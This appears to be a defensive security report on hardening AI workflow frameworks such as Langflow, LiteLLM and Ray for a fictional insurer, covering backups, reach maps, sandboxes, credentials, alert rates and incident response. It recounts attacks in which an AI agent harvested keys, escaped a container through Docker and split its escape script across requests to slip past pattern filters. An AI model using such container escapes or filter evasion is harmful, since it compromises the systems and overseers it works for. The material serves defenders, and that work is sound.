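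ENCFORGE encrypts files with a separate key for each run, then encrypts that key so that only the attacker can recover it. A victim who paid might therefore get the files back, which was much less likely in the June attack. The program contains no code for sending data over a network, and Clark saw no evidence of exfiltration in the July session. A victim would still have to replace every key and password the agent could have read, because it searched for them in both attacks.

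### What it costs to replace a model

Clark estimates that rebuilding a fine-tuned model for business use costs $75,000 to $500,000, which covers several training runs and the engineers' time. The estimate comes from a security vendor, and readers can't check it because the study gives no breakdown. Training one model can cost "upwards of $500,000", according to an earlier passage in the study, and that figure starts at the top of the rebuilding range.

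The estimate is of little use for any particular company. Tidewell trains its adapter overnight on twelve machines. If its training data survived, Tidewell might replace the adapter in a night or two for the price of renting those machines. If the data was lost too, twelve years of claims would have to be collected again before retraining could start. Tidewell should work out its own figure from its cloud bills and the hours its engineers recorded.

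A model file is an ordinary file, so a good copy will work exactly as the original did. Clark's claim that companies cannot restore encrypted model files is therefore true only of companies without a copy. A backup can't restore work done since it was made, and the same study recommends keeping offline or unchangeable copies for this reason.

### Copies that an intruder cannot destroy

A backup is useful only if the intruder can't delete it too. In June, the agent could list a company's backups from the Langflow server because the file store had a default password. Cloud storage has the same weakness if one credential controls everything. Halcyon's *Ransomware Operators Continue to Hone Techniques to Encrypt Data on the Cloud* (2025) describes attackers who used stolen Amazon credentials to encrypt their victims' files with Amazon's own encryption feature, supplying the keys themselves so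 that the victims could not decrypt the files. A backup in another folder of the same account would have given the victims little protection.

Tidewell could protect its assistant with the following procedure.

1. *List what a restart requires.* This includes the adapter, the exact version of the base model, the training data, the document index, the workflows and the settings of each framework. It also includes the keys that Langflow and LiteLLM use to encrypt their stored credentials. Without those keys, a perfect copy of either database would contain credentials that nobody could read.
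2. *Keep copies offline or make them unchangeable.* An offline copy is on a disk or tape that nobody has connected to the network. An *immutable* copy is in storage that refuses to change or delete it until a set date. The copies should be in a separate account with separate administrators, and the job that creates them should have permission to add files but not to remove them. Tidewell can test this by trying to delete a harmless copy with the job's credentials and then with those of its main cloud administrator.
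3. *Keep training data apart from models.* If one break-in destroys both, Tidewell can neither restore the adapter nor train another. Different machines are not enough if the same role can delete files on each of them.
4. *Record a hash of every file.* Staff should calculate the hash when they approve a model, store it away from the backups, and compare it before restoring. They should also test the model's answers, in case someone altered the file before its approval.
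5. *Keep several generations.* An automatic backup can copy encrypted files as faithfully as good ones. If it keeps only the latest version, it will replace the last usable copy.
6. *Time a complete restoration.* Staff should rebuild the assistant on empty machines, using only the copies and the written instructions, and stop the clock when it answers a fixed set of questions correctly.

A timed recovery test often reveals delays that a list of files does not show. Tidewell might restore the adapter in two minutes and the claims database in three hours, then find that rebuilding the document index takes another nine. If the company can manage without the assistant for only six hours, it needs a copy of the index as well as the documents. The test may also reveal that the recovery instructions are stored on a server that an attacker could encrypt.

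Tidewell can limit leaks by deleting old data, but it can't delete an unchangeable backup until its lock expires. A stolen backup of the claims database is as harmful as any other stolen copy, so Tidewell should encrypt its backups, keep the key somewhere else, and lock each backup only for as long as it might take to notice an attack.

### How often to make a copy

The right interval between saved copies depends on how much work the company is willing to repeat. Suppose Tidewell trains a much larger claims model at a cost of $12,000 a day and saves its progress to protected storage every five days. If an attacker destroys everything else just before the next copy, Tidewell loses five days of work, or $60,000. If an attack is equally likely at any moment, the average loss is half that, $30,000.

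In general, with training that costs *c* a day and a copy every *d* days,

largest loss = c × d

average loss = (c × d) / 2

| Interval between copies | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 days | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| 14 days | $168,000 | $84,000 |

Making copies daily instead of every five days would reduce the average loss from a destructive attack by $24,000. Over a 30-day training run, Tidewell would make 30 copies instead of 6. If each costs $50 in storage and staff time, the 24 extra copies cost $1,200. The extra copies pay for themselves if the chance of such an attack during the run is more than 5%, since 5% of $24,000 is $1,200. The threshold would be lower in practice, because the copies also protect against failed disks and mistaken deletions.

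These figures assume that the latest copy is good. An intruder who was inside for a week before encrypting anything could have tampered with the model in that time. If Tidewell can't tell whether that happened, it has to go back to a copy from before the break-in. With a copy every five days, it would then lose between 7 and 12 days of work, or $114,000 on average. Noticing the intruder sooner would bring the minimum loss below seven days, but making copies more often would not.

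The calculation also leaves out the cost of being without the model. If staff have to examine claims by hand while Tidewell retrains it, their time may cost more than the computing power.

### Limits, quotas and spare capacity

Backups don't help when a server is overloaded or keeps crashing. A company can instead limit individual requests, give each user or program a *quota* (a maximum share of some resource), or pay for spare capacity.

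| Cause | Request limits | Quotas | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly requests | Stop any single request from taking too much | Stop one account from crowding out the others | Delays the overload |
| Malformed input | Help only if they reject the faulty input | Little help, because one request may be enough | Helps if the gateway doesn't resend the request |
| Computing power taken by an intruder | No help, because the intruder's program doesn't send requests | Limit what one compromised program can use | Helps only if the intruder can't reach it |
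| Provider account exhausted or suspended | Slow the spending | Keep one application from using up the whole budget | A second provider can take over |

Quotas are usually the best value against overload. If no employee can use more than 2% of the inference server's capacity, an attacker needs 50 accounts to fill it. A second server would double the load the attacker must create, but it would also double Tidewell's bill, while the extra requests may cost the attacker nothing. Spare capacity is more useful against an ordinary failure or a busy day.

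The operating system or the cluster has to enforce the quota on computing power. Tidewell could limit Langflow's container to two processors, so that a cryptocurrency miner inside it could not slow down the inference server. The limit would no longer apply to an intruder who escaped from the container, as JADEPUFFER tried to do. An intruder on a Ray cluster can also use any spare machine that accepts jobs, so emergency reserves should be outside the cluster.

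A provider might suspend Tidewell's account if a thief uses a stolen key for prohibited requests. The spending caps described earlier would not prevent this, because a few such requests might cost only cents. The suspension could also cover every key on the account, including those that were not stolen. Tidewell could prepare a second provider, or a freely available model on its own machines, and have the gateway switch to it. The gateway should not hold the emergency key for the second provider until it is needed, because an intruder who takes over the gateway would otherwise have both keys.

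A replacement model may misread policies that the usual one handles correctly, and Tidewell may not be allowed to send customers' names to a different provider. Staff should therefore switch to the backup for an hour every few months and run the questions they use to test a restoration. If the answers aren't good enough for claims work, the assistant can still search policy documents and display the passages without calling a model.

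## Mapping a framework's reach and adding layers that cut it

The harm an intruder can do depends on the framework's reach, so a company can reduce several harms at once by finding the framework's connections and removing the ones it doesn't need. A reviewer at Tidewell, the freight insurer, could draw these connections as a *reach map* in four steps.

1. *List the assets.* These include credentials, databases, storage, machines and cloud roles, as well as other people's machines that install Tidewell's software. The reviewer also lists the interfaces that lead to them.
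2. *Draw the arrows.* An arrow goes from one item to another wherever control of one gives control of the other. It doesn't require a vulnerability, because an intruder can use a valid password as easily as its owner can.
3. *Mark what an intruder can reach.* The reviewer marks the framework's process, then everything its arrows lead to, then everything those items lead to, and stops when a round marks nothing new.
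4. *Test the arrows.* The reviewer tries each connection from inside the framework's own container, using harmless requests.

The software's developer may be able to help with the list. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint advice from seven agencies in five countries, including the NSA, tells companies to require the main developer of an AI system to provide a *threat model*, which describes who might attack the system and how. Langflow's developers can describe the kinds of credential their software stores, but they can't know which ones Tidewell's engineers have saved in it.

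### The document assistant's map

Suppose Tidewell has made none of the changes recommended so far. Langflow, its workflow builder, runs in a container on a cloud machine. An engineer once gave that container access to Docker's control interface for an experiment, and nobody revoked that access. Tidewell also publishes a small claims-filing program that customers such as Arden Shipping install from a package registry. Langflow still stores a key for publishing that program.

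| Control of | Gives control of | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow's process | Stored keys | Langflow decrypts them to use them |
| Langflow's process | Docker interface | The container has access to it |
| Langflow's process | Metadata service | Any program on the machine can ask it for credentials |
| Stored keys | User database | One of them is its password |
| Stored keys | Package registry | One of them permits publishing |
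| Package registry | Customers' machines | Customers install what Tidewell publishes |
| Docker interface | Host machine | Docker can start a container with full rights over the host |
| Host machine | Cloud role | The role belongs to the machine |
| Metadata service | Cloud role | It supplies the role's temporary credentials |
| Cloud role | Model storage | The role can read and change it |
| Cloud role | Backups | They are in the same cloud account |

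From Langflow's process, the first round of marking reaches the keys, the Docker interface and the metadata service. The second reaches the user database, the package registry, the host and the cloud role, and the third reaches the customers' machines, the model storage and the backups. The Docker interface and the metadata service are only ways in, so they don't count as assets. An intruder who has broken into Langflow alone can therefore reach eight assets.

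The reviewer can now remove arrows and repeat the marking.

| Change | Assets still within reach |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Block the metadata service | 8 |
| Remove Docker access | 7 |
| Remove the registry key | 6 |
| Remove Docker access and the registry key | 5 |
| Remove Docker access and block the metadata service | 4 |
| Make all three changes | 2 |

Blocking the metadata service alone protects nothing, because an intruder can still get the cloud role through Docker and the host. Removing Docker access alone protects only the host, because the metadata service still supplies the role. Together, the two changes protect four assets. Someone who evaluated them one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither was worth much.

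After all three changes, an intruder can reach only the stored keys and the user database, which Langflow needs to work. But the count treats every asset as equal, and the user database contains conversations about customers' claims. Tidewell should write the likely cost of losing each asset beside it. The map also leaves out the gateway, the claims lookup and the Ray cluster to keep the example small, but a real map should include them.

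Blocking the metadata service would stop Langflow from reading policy documents, because it uses the cloud role to do so. Tidewell could move the document search to a separate service that has its own role and returns only the relevant passages, or it could let Langflow keep the role but restrict it to the policy folder. In that case, with the Docker access and the registry key also removed, an intruder could reach three assets: the keys, the user database and a role that no longer gives access to the models or backups.

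The July 2026 attack on a Langflow server followed much of this map. Clark reports that the agent tried the credentials it found against internal databases and caches before it turned to Docker. Clark also notes that Langflow has no legitimate reason to create containers. One attack, possibly on a decoy, can't show how often intruders take this route.

### Private networks and logins

Each route on the map starts at an interface the attacker can reach. A company can take an interface off the public internet by giving the server only an internal address. Staff then connect through a virtual private network (VPN) or through a proxy server that checks each person's login before passing on a request.

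The editor can stay private even if the assistant has public users. Tidewell could put Langflow behind a web server that forwards questions to a single workflow and rejects all other requests, including those to the code-checking endpoint.

The main drawbacks of a private network are the time it takes to run and the inconvenience to users. Contractors and brokers need accounts, somebody has to support them, and nobody can work if the VPN fails. Private networking may also be unfinished in the product a company has chosen. InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026) reports that it was still in preview when the gateway was released for general use in November.

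This layer fails when the attacker is already inside the network, for example on an employee's infected laptop. Malicious web pages got inside similarly when they attacked Ray through developers' browsers. Internal interfaces therefore need logins too, although logins can also fail, as they did in the attacks on Langflow and LiteLLM.

The two layers protect more if different software provides them. When Langflow checks its own logins, a company depends on the same code for the login and for everything behind it. With a separate proxy in front, an attacker would have to get past the proxy before trying to exploit a flaw in Langflow. An administrator can check both layers by opening the editor from two places. A home connection should get no answer, and an ordinary office laptop should get only the proxy's login page.

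A filter that searches requests for known attacks is a poor substitute for either layer. In the July attack, the agent sent its first escape script one line per request. Clark explains that a filter looking for known patterns would therefore classify each request as harmless.

### Separate places to run code

A company may want its developers to run code in a workflow builder without giving that code access to everything the builder can reach. It can run the code in a *sandbox*, which is a restricted environment. The builder sends the code and its input to the sandbox, which runs the code and returns a result. The builder then deletes the sandbox. The sandbox needs no stored keys, cloud role or Docker access, and often no network connection.

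Deleting the sandbox after use also deletes anything an intruder installed in it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends such single-use infrastructure where possible. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents.

Sandboxes slow workflows down because each one has to start before it can run anything. They also restrict developers, because someone has to arrange a connection for any block that needs to call an outside service. Developers will feel pressure to save time by copying a key into the sandbox, which makes the key available to any code that runs there.

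A sandbox also protects only against code that the builder sends to it. The attack on Langflow's public workflows took effect before the workflow started, so a sandbox that received code only after that point would not have stopped it. The builder must also treat whatever the sandbox returns as untrusted text, or an attacker could use the result to attack the builder.

Tidewell's assistant only searches policies and looks up claims, so the company could turn off custom code and avoid these drawbacks. But Langflow's setting for this has had gaps, which is a reason to isolate all of Langflow as well.

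### Containers and virtual machines

A company can isolate a program in a container or a *virtual machine* (VM). Containers share their host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let an intruder escape from any of them. A VM has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. An intruder who takes over the VM's kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor to get out.

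The additional barrier uses more memory because every VM runs its own operating system, which staff have to keep up to date. Ordinary VMs start more slowly than containers, although some lightweight ones start in under a second. Sharing one GPU among several VMs is harder than sharing it among containers, which matters for an inference server but not for Langflow.

The choice between them matters less than what the company connects to them. In both the Kestra intrusion that Microsoft investigated and the July attack on Langflow, the intruders needed no kernel flaw because the container had access to Docker's interface. A VM without that access but with the same stored keys and cloud role would still let an intruder reach seven of the eight assets on Tidewell's map.

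Making the Docker interface read-only inside the container, as some administrators do, doesn't stop a program from sending commands through it, because the setting protects only the file that represents the interface. If a workflow has to start containers, Tidewell can put a small service between the workflow and Docker that starts one approved image with fixed settings.

NSA and partner agencies recommend running models in hardened containers or VMs and don't prefer either. It would be reasonable to use VMs for code written by strangers or by a model, and unprivileged containers for software the company has chosen. Tidewell can test a VM or container by placing a marker file on the host and trying to read it from inside.

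### Roles that permit less

The cloud checks each request from a program against the permissions in the program's role. Under least privilege, the role includes only the permissions the program's task requires, so an intruder who obtains its credentials can do little beyond that task.

It is difficult to find out which permissions the task requires. Engineers can run the assistant for a few weeks, record which permissions it uses and remove the others, but the record may miss a quarterly job. When that job fails, someone under pressure may restore the old, broad role and forget to narrow it again.

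A role can also give more access than its permissions suggest. If training jobs on Ray are allowed to start new machines and choose a role for each, an intruder with that permission could start a machine with an administrator's role and use that role's access. This is *privilege escalation*, gaining rights that nobody intended to grant. CISA (2026) named it as a risk when announcing joint guidance on *agentic AI*, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy.

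On the map, privilege escalation is an arrow from one role to another. A reviewer will miss it by checking only which files a role can open, and should also check whether the role can change permissions, create credentials or start anything that has a different role. Tidewell could still let its training jobs start machines, as long as the cloud blocks the jobs from giving those machines any role except the one meant for training.

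### Stored credentials

Before protecting a credential, Tidewell should ask whether the program needs it. Langflow doesn't publish packages, so only the release pipeline should have the registry key. Tidewell can delete Langflow's copy and issue a new key to the pipeline, in case someone has already copied the old one. This puts the registry and the customers' machines out of an intruder's reach and takes perhaps an hour.

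A *credential store*, or vault, is a separate service that can hold the credentials Langflow does need. It checks which program is requesting a credential, supplies the credential and records the request. A stolen copy of Langflow's disk or database then contains no usable passwords.

The store is much less effective against an intruder who is still in Langflow, because code running there can identify itself as Langflow and request every credential Langflow is allowed to use. If other programs share Langflow's identity, the intruder gets their credentials too. The assistant also depends on the store, since Langflow may be unable to restart while the store is down.

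Another program has to use a credential on Langflow's behalf to keep a live intruder from copying it. Tidewell's gateway does this with the provider keys. A *hardware security module*, a device that performs calculations with a key but doesn't release it, does the same for encryption keys. NSA and partner agencies recommend such modules for the keys that protect model weights, outputs and logs, and warn against keeping encrypted data and its key in one place. An intruder can still ask the gateway or the module to use a key, but loses that ability once Tidewell has removed them from Langflow.

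### Permitted destinations

A company can also limit where a framework connects by using a firewall or proxy that allows only listed destinations. This makes it harder for an intruder to download tools or send out data. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list where possible, with all necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway.

Langflow's list can be very short because it only needs to reach its database, the gateway, the claims lookup and the document search, all inside Tidewell's network. LiteLLM contacts the outside model providers, so only its list needs their addresses. Keeping the lists correct takes work, because a new tool won't function until somebody adds its destination, and software updates have to come from an internal copy of the package registry.

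An intruder can still send stolen data to a permitted destination. If the list includes a code-sharing site or a cloud storage service where anyone can open an account, the intruder can use their own account there. The Ray attackers kept their scripts on code-sharing sites. The lookup that turns a site's name into an address can also carry a little data, and the attackers on Wiz's decoys used one as a signal. The list should therefore name specific accounts or storage folders where the product allows it, and Langflow should be able to look up only internal names.

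The list doesn't restrict replies to requests that come from outside. Clark found that the agent in the July attack read some of its results in Langflow's error messages. The script that attacked the host started its new container from an internal image, so that step needed no outside connection either.

Limiting destinations also does nothing to prevent destruction. An intruder who can reach the user database can delete it without sending any data out of the company. Limits on the volume of outgoing data have the same weakness, because both controls protect mainly against theft. Removing an arrow protects an asset against both theft and destruction.

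### When layers multiply

Security specialists call the use of several layers *defence in depth*. The argument for it is that an attacker must get past all of them, so even mediocre layers can be strong together. Suppose that someone who wants Tidewell's adapter has to get past a login, a sandbox, a limited cloud role and a list of permitted destinations. In this invented example, the chances that they fail are 0.3, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes the others no more likely, the chance that all four fail is

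0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.006

or 6 in 1,000. No single layer here is better than 80% reliable, yet together they stop 99.4% of attempts.

But real layers often have something in common. Suppose one administrator credential can turn off the login, open the sandbox, widen the role and edit the destination list, and there is a 5% chance that the attacker has it. If *s* is the chance of such a shared failure and *p* is the chance that the separate layers all fail, then

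chance that everything fails = s + (1 − s) × p

The chance of success here is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006, or about 0.056. The shared credential makes success more than nine times as likely and accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk.

| Improvement | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| Halve the chance that one of the four layers fails | 5.3% |
| Add another layer that fails 30% of the time, under the same administrator | 5.2% |
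| Halve the chance that the attacker has the administrator credential | 3.1% |

Tidewell would therefore gain much more by protecting the administrator credential than by buying another product that the same administrator controls. NSA and partner agencies recommend that administrators work from dedicated, secured computers and use a login method that resists phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing their credentials. One example is a security key that does not work on a fake login page. Tidewell could also divide the work so that no single account controls all four layers. In the October attack on LiteLLM, one account owner's token could have been used to remove the rule meant to restrict releases.

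Layers may also fail together because some attackers are more skilled than others. Suppose two layers each stop 80% of attackers. If their failures were independent, 4% of attackers would get past both. Now suppose that half the attackers are beginners, who get past each layer 5% of the time, and half are experts, who do so 35% of the time. Each layer still stops 80% overall, but 6.25% get past both, because an attacker who gets past one layer is more likely to be an expert, and so more likely to get past the other. NSA and partner agencies give a related warning that advanced attackers often combine methods and so penetrate layered defences more effectively.

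Multiplying the probabilities also works only if the attacker has to get through every layer. If the Docker interface offers a way around both the sandbox and the limited role, the attacker only has to get past the login and the destination list. The chance of success is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, 20 times the original figure, even if the two bypassed layers work perfectly. A company should therefore map the framework's reach before counting its layers.

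Nobody can measure these chances precisely for a particular company, so the calculation is more useful for comparing improvements than for predicting a break-in. The chances also change with the attacker's persistence, because a sandbox that withstands one attempt may not withstand a hundred. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to assume that capable AI agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

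### Official guidance and the map

NSA and partner agencies wrote their advice for organisations that use their own premises or a private cloud to run AI systems developed by someone else. Much of Tidewell's system fits that description. The agencies recommend most of the layers discussed here, including logins on interfaces, firewalls with lists of permitted connections, least privilege and isolated storage for model weights. But they mention neither Docker's control interface nor the metadata service. Least privilege covers both in principle, but a reviewer using the document as a checklist could overlook them.

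The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing more detailed guidance. Its preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), gives each security practice two separate priorities from 1 (highest) to 3, one for securing AI systems and one for resisting attackers who use AI.

| Practice | Priority for securing AI | Priority for resisting AI-enabled attacks |
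|---|---|---|
| Mapping permitted network traffic and data flows | 1 | 2 |
| Least privilege | 1 | 1 |
| Managing identities and credentials | 1 | 1 |
| Preventing unauthorised software from running | 2 | 1 |
| Protecting networks from unauthorised access | 2 | 1 |
| Checking the identity of users and programs | 3 | 2 |
| Maintaining and updating software | 3 | 1 |

The draft gives mapping a high priority, which supports the general approach, but it describes a different kind of map. Megas and colleagues suggest dividing network traffic into four groups by source: the organisation's people, its ordinary automated programs, its AI, and anything outside the organisation. Such a map would probably miss two of Tidewell's most dangerous arrows, because Langflow reaches Docker's interface through a file on its own machine, not over the network, and the stored registry key produces no traffic until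 someone uses it.

The draft gives login checks and updates a low priority of 3, even though many of this year's attacks began with a missing login or an old version. The 3 may mean that AI changes little about how to do this work, since the draft's only comment on both practices is that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The draft is not consistent about this, however, since it gives some other practices with the same comment a 2. A company would be making a serious mistake if it treated the numbers as a timetable and left its logins until last.

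The two columns are also hard to separate in practice. When an AI agent breaks into an outdated Langflow server, the company is both securing an AI system and resisting an AI-enabled attack, so updating the server has priority 3 and priority 1 at once. Tidewell should use the higher priority, 1. Megas and colleagues asked reviewers how AI-specific considerations should affect the priorities, so the ranking may change. According to the project's page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), NIST staff held three more working sessions in April and May 2026 and are still reviewing comments.

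In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA came closer to a reach map by advising organisations to map and restrict the ways an agent could communicate without permission or keep itself running, especially channels for copying model weights. The advice mainly covers agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker's involvement, and it explicitly excludes actions caused by prompt injection from its definition of a "control incident". This distinction makes little difference to the map, because if Langflow can reach the backups, so can a human intruder, a manipulated model or an agent that has misunderstood its task.

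The guidance that CISA announced in May, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, has a wider audience. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) describes it as guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agentic AI systems, so it would apply to Tidewell if the company let its assistant pay claims or change records.

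### Measured effects and expert judgement

The official documents are better evidence of what experts recommend than of how much each layer helps. NSA and partner agencies give no figures for how much any of their measures reduces harm. Megas and colleagues drew on a public workshop and three working sessions, so their priorities are also expert judgement. Such judgement deserves some weight, particularly when agencies from several countries agree, but the agencies cite one another's work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

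Researchers have proposed many more defences than the official guidance contains. Moia and colleagues found 2,217 references on attacks against language models and defences for them, and selected 198 for their review. They matched each kind of defence to the attacks it weakens and the stage of development where a company would use it, which can help a reviewer find a defence for a particular arrow. But the selected works propose attacks or defences, and a proposal isn't evidence of how often companies that adopt it avoid a loss.

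Measuring that would be difficult even with good records. Companies with narrow cloud roles probably also install updates quickly and employ more security staff, so a simple comparison would overstate the benefit of the roles. Companies also tend to keep break-ins secret, and may never notice an attack that a layer stopped.

The evidence for these layers therefore differs in kind. The case for removing Docker access is strong, because it follows from how Docker works and intruders have used that access. The case for requiring a login on Ray's job interface is similar, since the attackers in both campaigns had no credentials. Choosing VMs over containers depends more on judgement. VMs add a real barrier, but neither the Kestra intrusion nor the July attack on Langflow involved a kernel flaw, so it is unclear how much harm they would have prevented.

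Tidewell can at least measure the effect of its changes on its own map. It could put a harmless marker in each of the eight assets and hire testers who start with the ability to run code inside a test copy of Langflow. Suppose they retrieve seven markers in a week. After the changes, a different team that hasn't seen the first report should also try for a week. If that team retrieves only two, the changes have probably worked, although a more skilled team might still find another route.

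NSA and partner agencies recommend bringing in outside testers before a system goes into use. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI testers only where an action outside the agreed limits could not harm critical systems. Tidewell's test copy should therefore have its own cloud account, invented claims and no registry key. The marker for the customers' machines should be on a spare computer that installs packages from a test registry.

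## Detecting a compromise and recovering from it

Some intruders will get past every layer of defense, so a company also needs a way to detect them. Unfamiliar code is a warning sign on most web servers, but Langflow and Ray routinely run it by design, so defenders have to look for actions that the framework's work doesn't require.

### Six signals and their innocent explanations

| Signal | What it may mean | Likely false alarm |
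|---|---|---|
| A web process starts a shell (a program that runs typed commands) | An intruder is running commands through the framework | LiteLLM starts an MCP server from its settings, or an engineer is doing maintenance |
| An application creates a container | An intruder is trying to reach the host machine | A workflow tool runs each task in its own container |
| A server contacts a new destination | Stolen data is leaving, or a miner is reaching its pool | Someone added a model provider, or the software is updating |
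| A key's use changes suddenly | A thief is using it or selling access to it | A new project has started, or a bug has raised the cost of each request |
| Many model files get new names | Ransomware is encrypting them | An engineer is converting old files to safetensors |
| Hardware readings contradict the dashboard | A hidden program is using the machine | An idle inference server has reserved GPU memory |

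In the LiteLLM intrusion that Microsoft investigated, the earliest useful sign was the gateway starting shells and Python programs, which it doesn't need for forwarding requests. Microsoft's suggested searches combine several clues, such as a gateway that starts a shell with a command mentioning the database password. A single clue may only reflect an administrator's work.

Code that runs inside the framework's own process may never start a shell. In the RAGFlow compromise, the first trace was an outgoing request from the server to an address the attackers were watching. They ran code on the server several days later. An alarm for outgoing requests to new destinations might have given the company those days to respond, though we can't tell from one case how often attackers leave such a gap.

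The destination of traffic is a stronger clue than its type or volume. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that miners on Ray clusters used encrypted connections on the same port as ordinary secure websites. The LiteLLM intruders sent out database records in small pieces, which an alarm based only on volume could miss.

A sudden rise in spending can come from a bug. In July 2026, LiteLLM released two versions that stopped one coding assistant from reusing stored prompts on Amazon's model service. Customers who reported the problem were spending two to three times as much each day for the same usage. An administrator who sees the bill rise should check whether the number of requests or their senders have changed. If neither has, a bug is more likely than theft.

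Alerts for mass renaming come only after files have been lost, because ENCFORGE, the ransomware for model files, encrypts each file before renaming it. They are still useful, since antivirus programs did not recognise ENCFORGE when Clark analysed it. Staff can rule out a conversion job by checking which program is renaming the files and whether the new ones still open as models.

Hardware readings can also mislead. On one hijacked Ray cluster, the dashboard showed no GPU activity while a hidden program held most of a card's memory. But vLLM normally reserves most of a GPU's memory when it starts, so full memory on an idle card is weak evidence of a compromise. Power consumption is a better clue because a miner keeps the card working. The reading should come from outside the machine, where an intruder can't alter it.

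High memory use can also come from a bug rather than an attack. In September, a bug in LiteLLM 1.100.0 doubled a record of failed requests with every retry, until one process reached 61 GB and the system began shutting processes down. An operator could easily have mistaken this for a denial-of-service attack.

### How many alerts can a small team read?

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary work, so even an accurate signal can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose Tidewell, the freight insurer, monitors 20 servers and divides each server's day into five-minute periods. That makes 172,800 periods in 30 days, and an intruder is active in six of them.

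In this invented example, a framework starts a shell in 90% of attack periods and 1% of ordinary ones. It contacts a new destination in 80% of attack periods and 0.5% of ordinary ones.

| Rule for raising an alert | False alarms in 30 days | Attack periods detected, on average | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 1,728 | 5.4 of 6 | 0.3% |
| New destination | 864 | 4.8 of 6 | 0.6% |
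| Both, if unrelated | 9 | 4.3 of 6 | 33% |
| Both, if updates often cause both | 173 | 4.3 of 6 | 2.4% |

The shell signal alone produces about 58 false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 9.6 hours a day, and a team of two would soon stop reading them.

If the two signals are unrelated, an ordinary period triggers both with a probability of 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005. The team then gets about nine false alarms a month, and a third of all alerts are real. But a software update may both start a shell and contact a new address. If one in ten ordinary periods with a shell also has a new destination, the team gets almost six false alarms a day. That is still manageable, at about an hour's work, and Tidewell could reduce it by matching alerts against a list of planned updates.

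Requiring both signals also makes short attacks easier to miss. If the signals occur independently during an attack, both appear in 72% of attack periods. An intruder who is active for half an hour will very probably trigger an alert, but one who needs only five minutes will go undetected 28% of the time, compared with 10% if the shell signal alone were enough to trigger an alert.

The current US incident response guidance, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), recommends combining data from several sources and filtering it before people read it. It also recommends continuously copying logs to a few separate log servers. This matters for Langflow because an intruder who has Langflow's permissions may be able to delete its local logs.

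A few events are rare enough to justify an alert on their own, such as Langflow creating a container, which it never needs to do, or a new login key appearing for the root account. Any such key should have a known owner. Tidewell can add another signal by storing a *decoy credential*, a key that no program uses, beside Langflow's real ones. The decoy should grant no access, and the cloud service should report every attempt to use it.

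A decoy key may expose thieves who test the keys they steal. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) describes Wiz's finding that the group behind the malicious LiteLLM packages used the tool TruffleHog to check which stolen keys still worked. Within 24 hours of confirming a key, the group began exploring the victim's cloud account. A decoy could have raised the alarm during the check. False alarms would probably come from the company's own security scans, because defenders use TruffleHog too.

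### Isolate the server or watch the intruder?

Once an alert looks real, Tidewell can cut the intruder off immediately or watch for a while. Watching may reveal a second way in or another compromised machine. If Tidewell closes only the route it has noticed, an intruder who has another route will know they have been detected and use it more carefully.

NIST advises weighing the value of watching the attacker against the need to recover quickly, but warns that deliberate delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more rights or reach other systems. For AI frameworks, the danger usually outweighs the benefit. The agent that attacked a Langflow server in July took about five and a half minutes to build a working escape from its container, and a thief could copy Tidewell's adapter in seconds.

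Tidewell should therefore isolate the server immediately, but not switch it off. Switching it off would erase its memory, which may hold the only copy of the intruder's program. If the server is a virtual machine, staff can pause it and save its memory, which stops the intruder and keeps much of the evidence that staff might have gathered by watching the intruder.

Observing an attacker is reasonable only in a copy of the system that has fake data, no working keys and no outside connections. Staff should set a time limit for the observation and have someone ready to end it. NIST advises consulting the legal department before redirecting an attacker into such a system.

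Whether software should isolate servers automatically depends partly on the false-alarm rate. If each false alarm takes a server offline for half an hour, nine a month cause 4.5 hours of downtime, while 173 cause more than 86. Tidewell could automate isolation when a Langflow server creates a container, and let a person decide when the evidence is weaker. That person needs written authority to disconnect the assistant at 2 a.m. without finding a manager.

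### The order of response

The steps below first stop the loss, then save the information that later steps would destroy. Several people can work on different steps at once, but nobody should restore the service before the earlier steps are complete.

1. *Cut the connections.* Staff should block outgoing traffic at a firewall outside the compromised machine, where the intruder can't undo the change. They should also block incoming requests, since an intruder can send commands and read results through the framework's own interface. If a program is encrypting files, they should pause the machine too, because ENCFORGE doesn't need a network connection.
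2. *Preserve evidence.* Staff should save the memory first, then the disk, the gateway's logs, Ray's job history and the cloud account's records. They should prevent automatic restarts, which can replace a compromised container and everything in it. A hash of each copy will show whether anyone has changed it. Access needs limits, because the copies may contain credentials. In March, LiteLLM disclosed that some custom checks had caused callers' keys to appear in its logs as plain text.
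3. *Revoke credentials from a clean machine.* An intruder could read replacement keys typed on a compromised one. Staff should begin with credentials that can create others, such as administrator accounts, then cancel those that can publish software, move money or delete data. They should also end open sessions, because changing a password may leave existing logins active.
4. *Rebuild instead of cleaning.* Staff can delete every malicious file they find and still miss one. The Ray attackers hid commands in a file that runs whenever a user opens a shell, in addition to their scheduled tasks and disguised services. A new machine built from an image that predates the break-in removes all of these at once.
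5. *Check models and packages.* Staff should compare each file with a hash recorded before the break-in and stored elsewhere. They should also look for signs of the attack in backups before using them.
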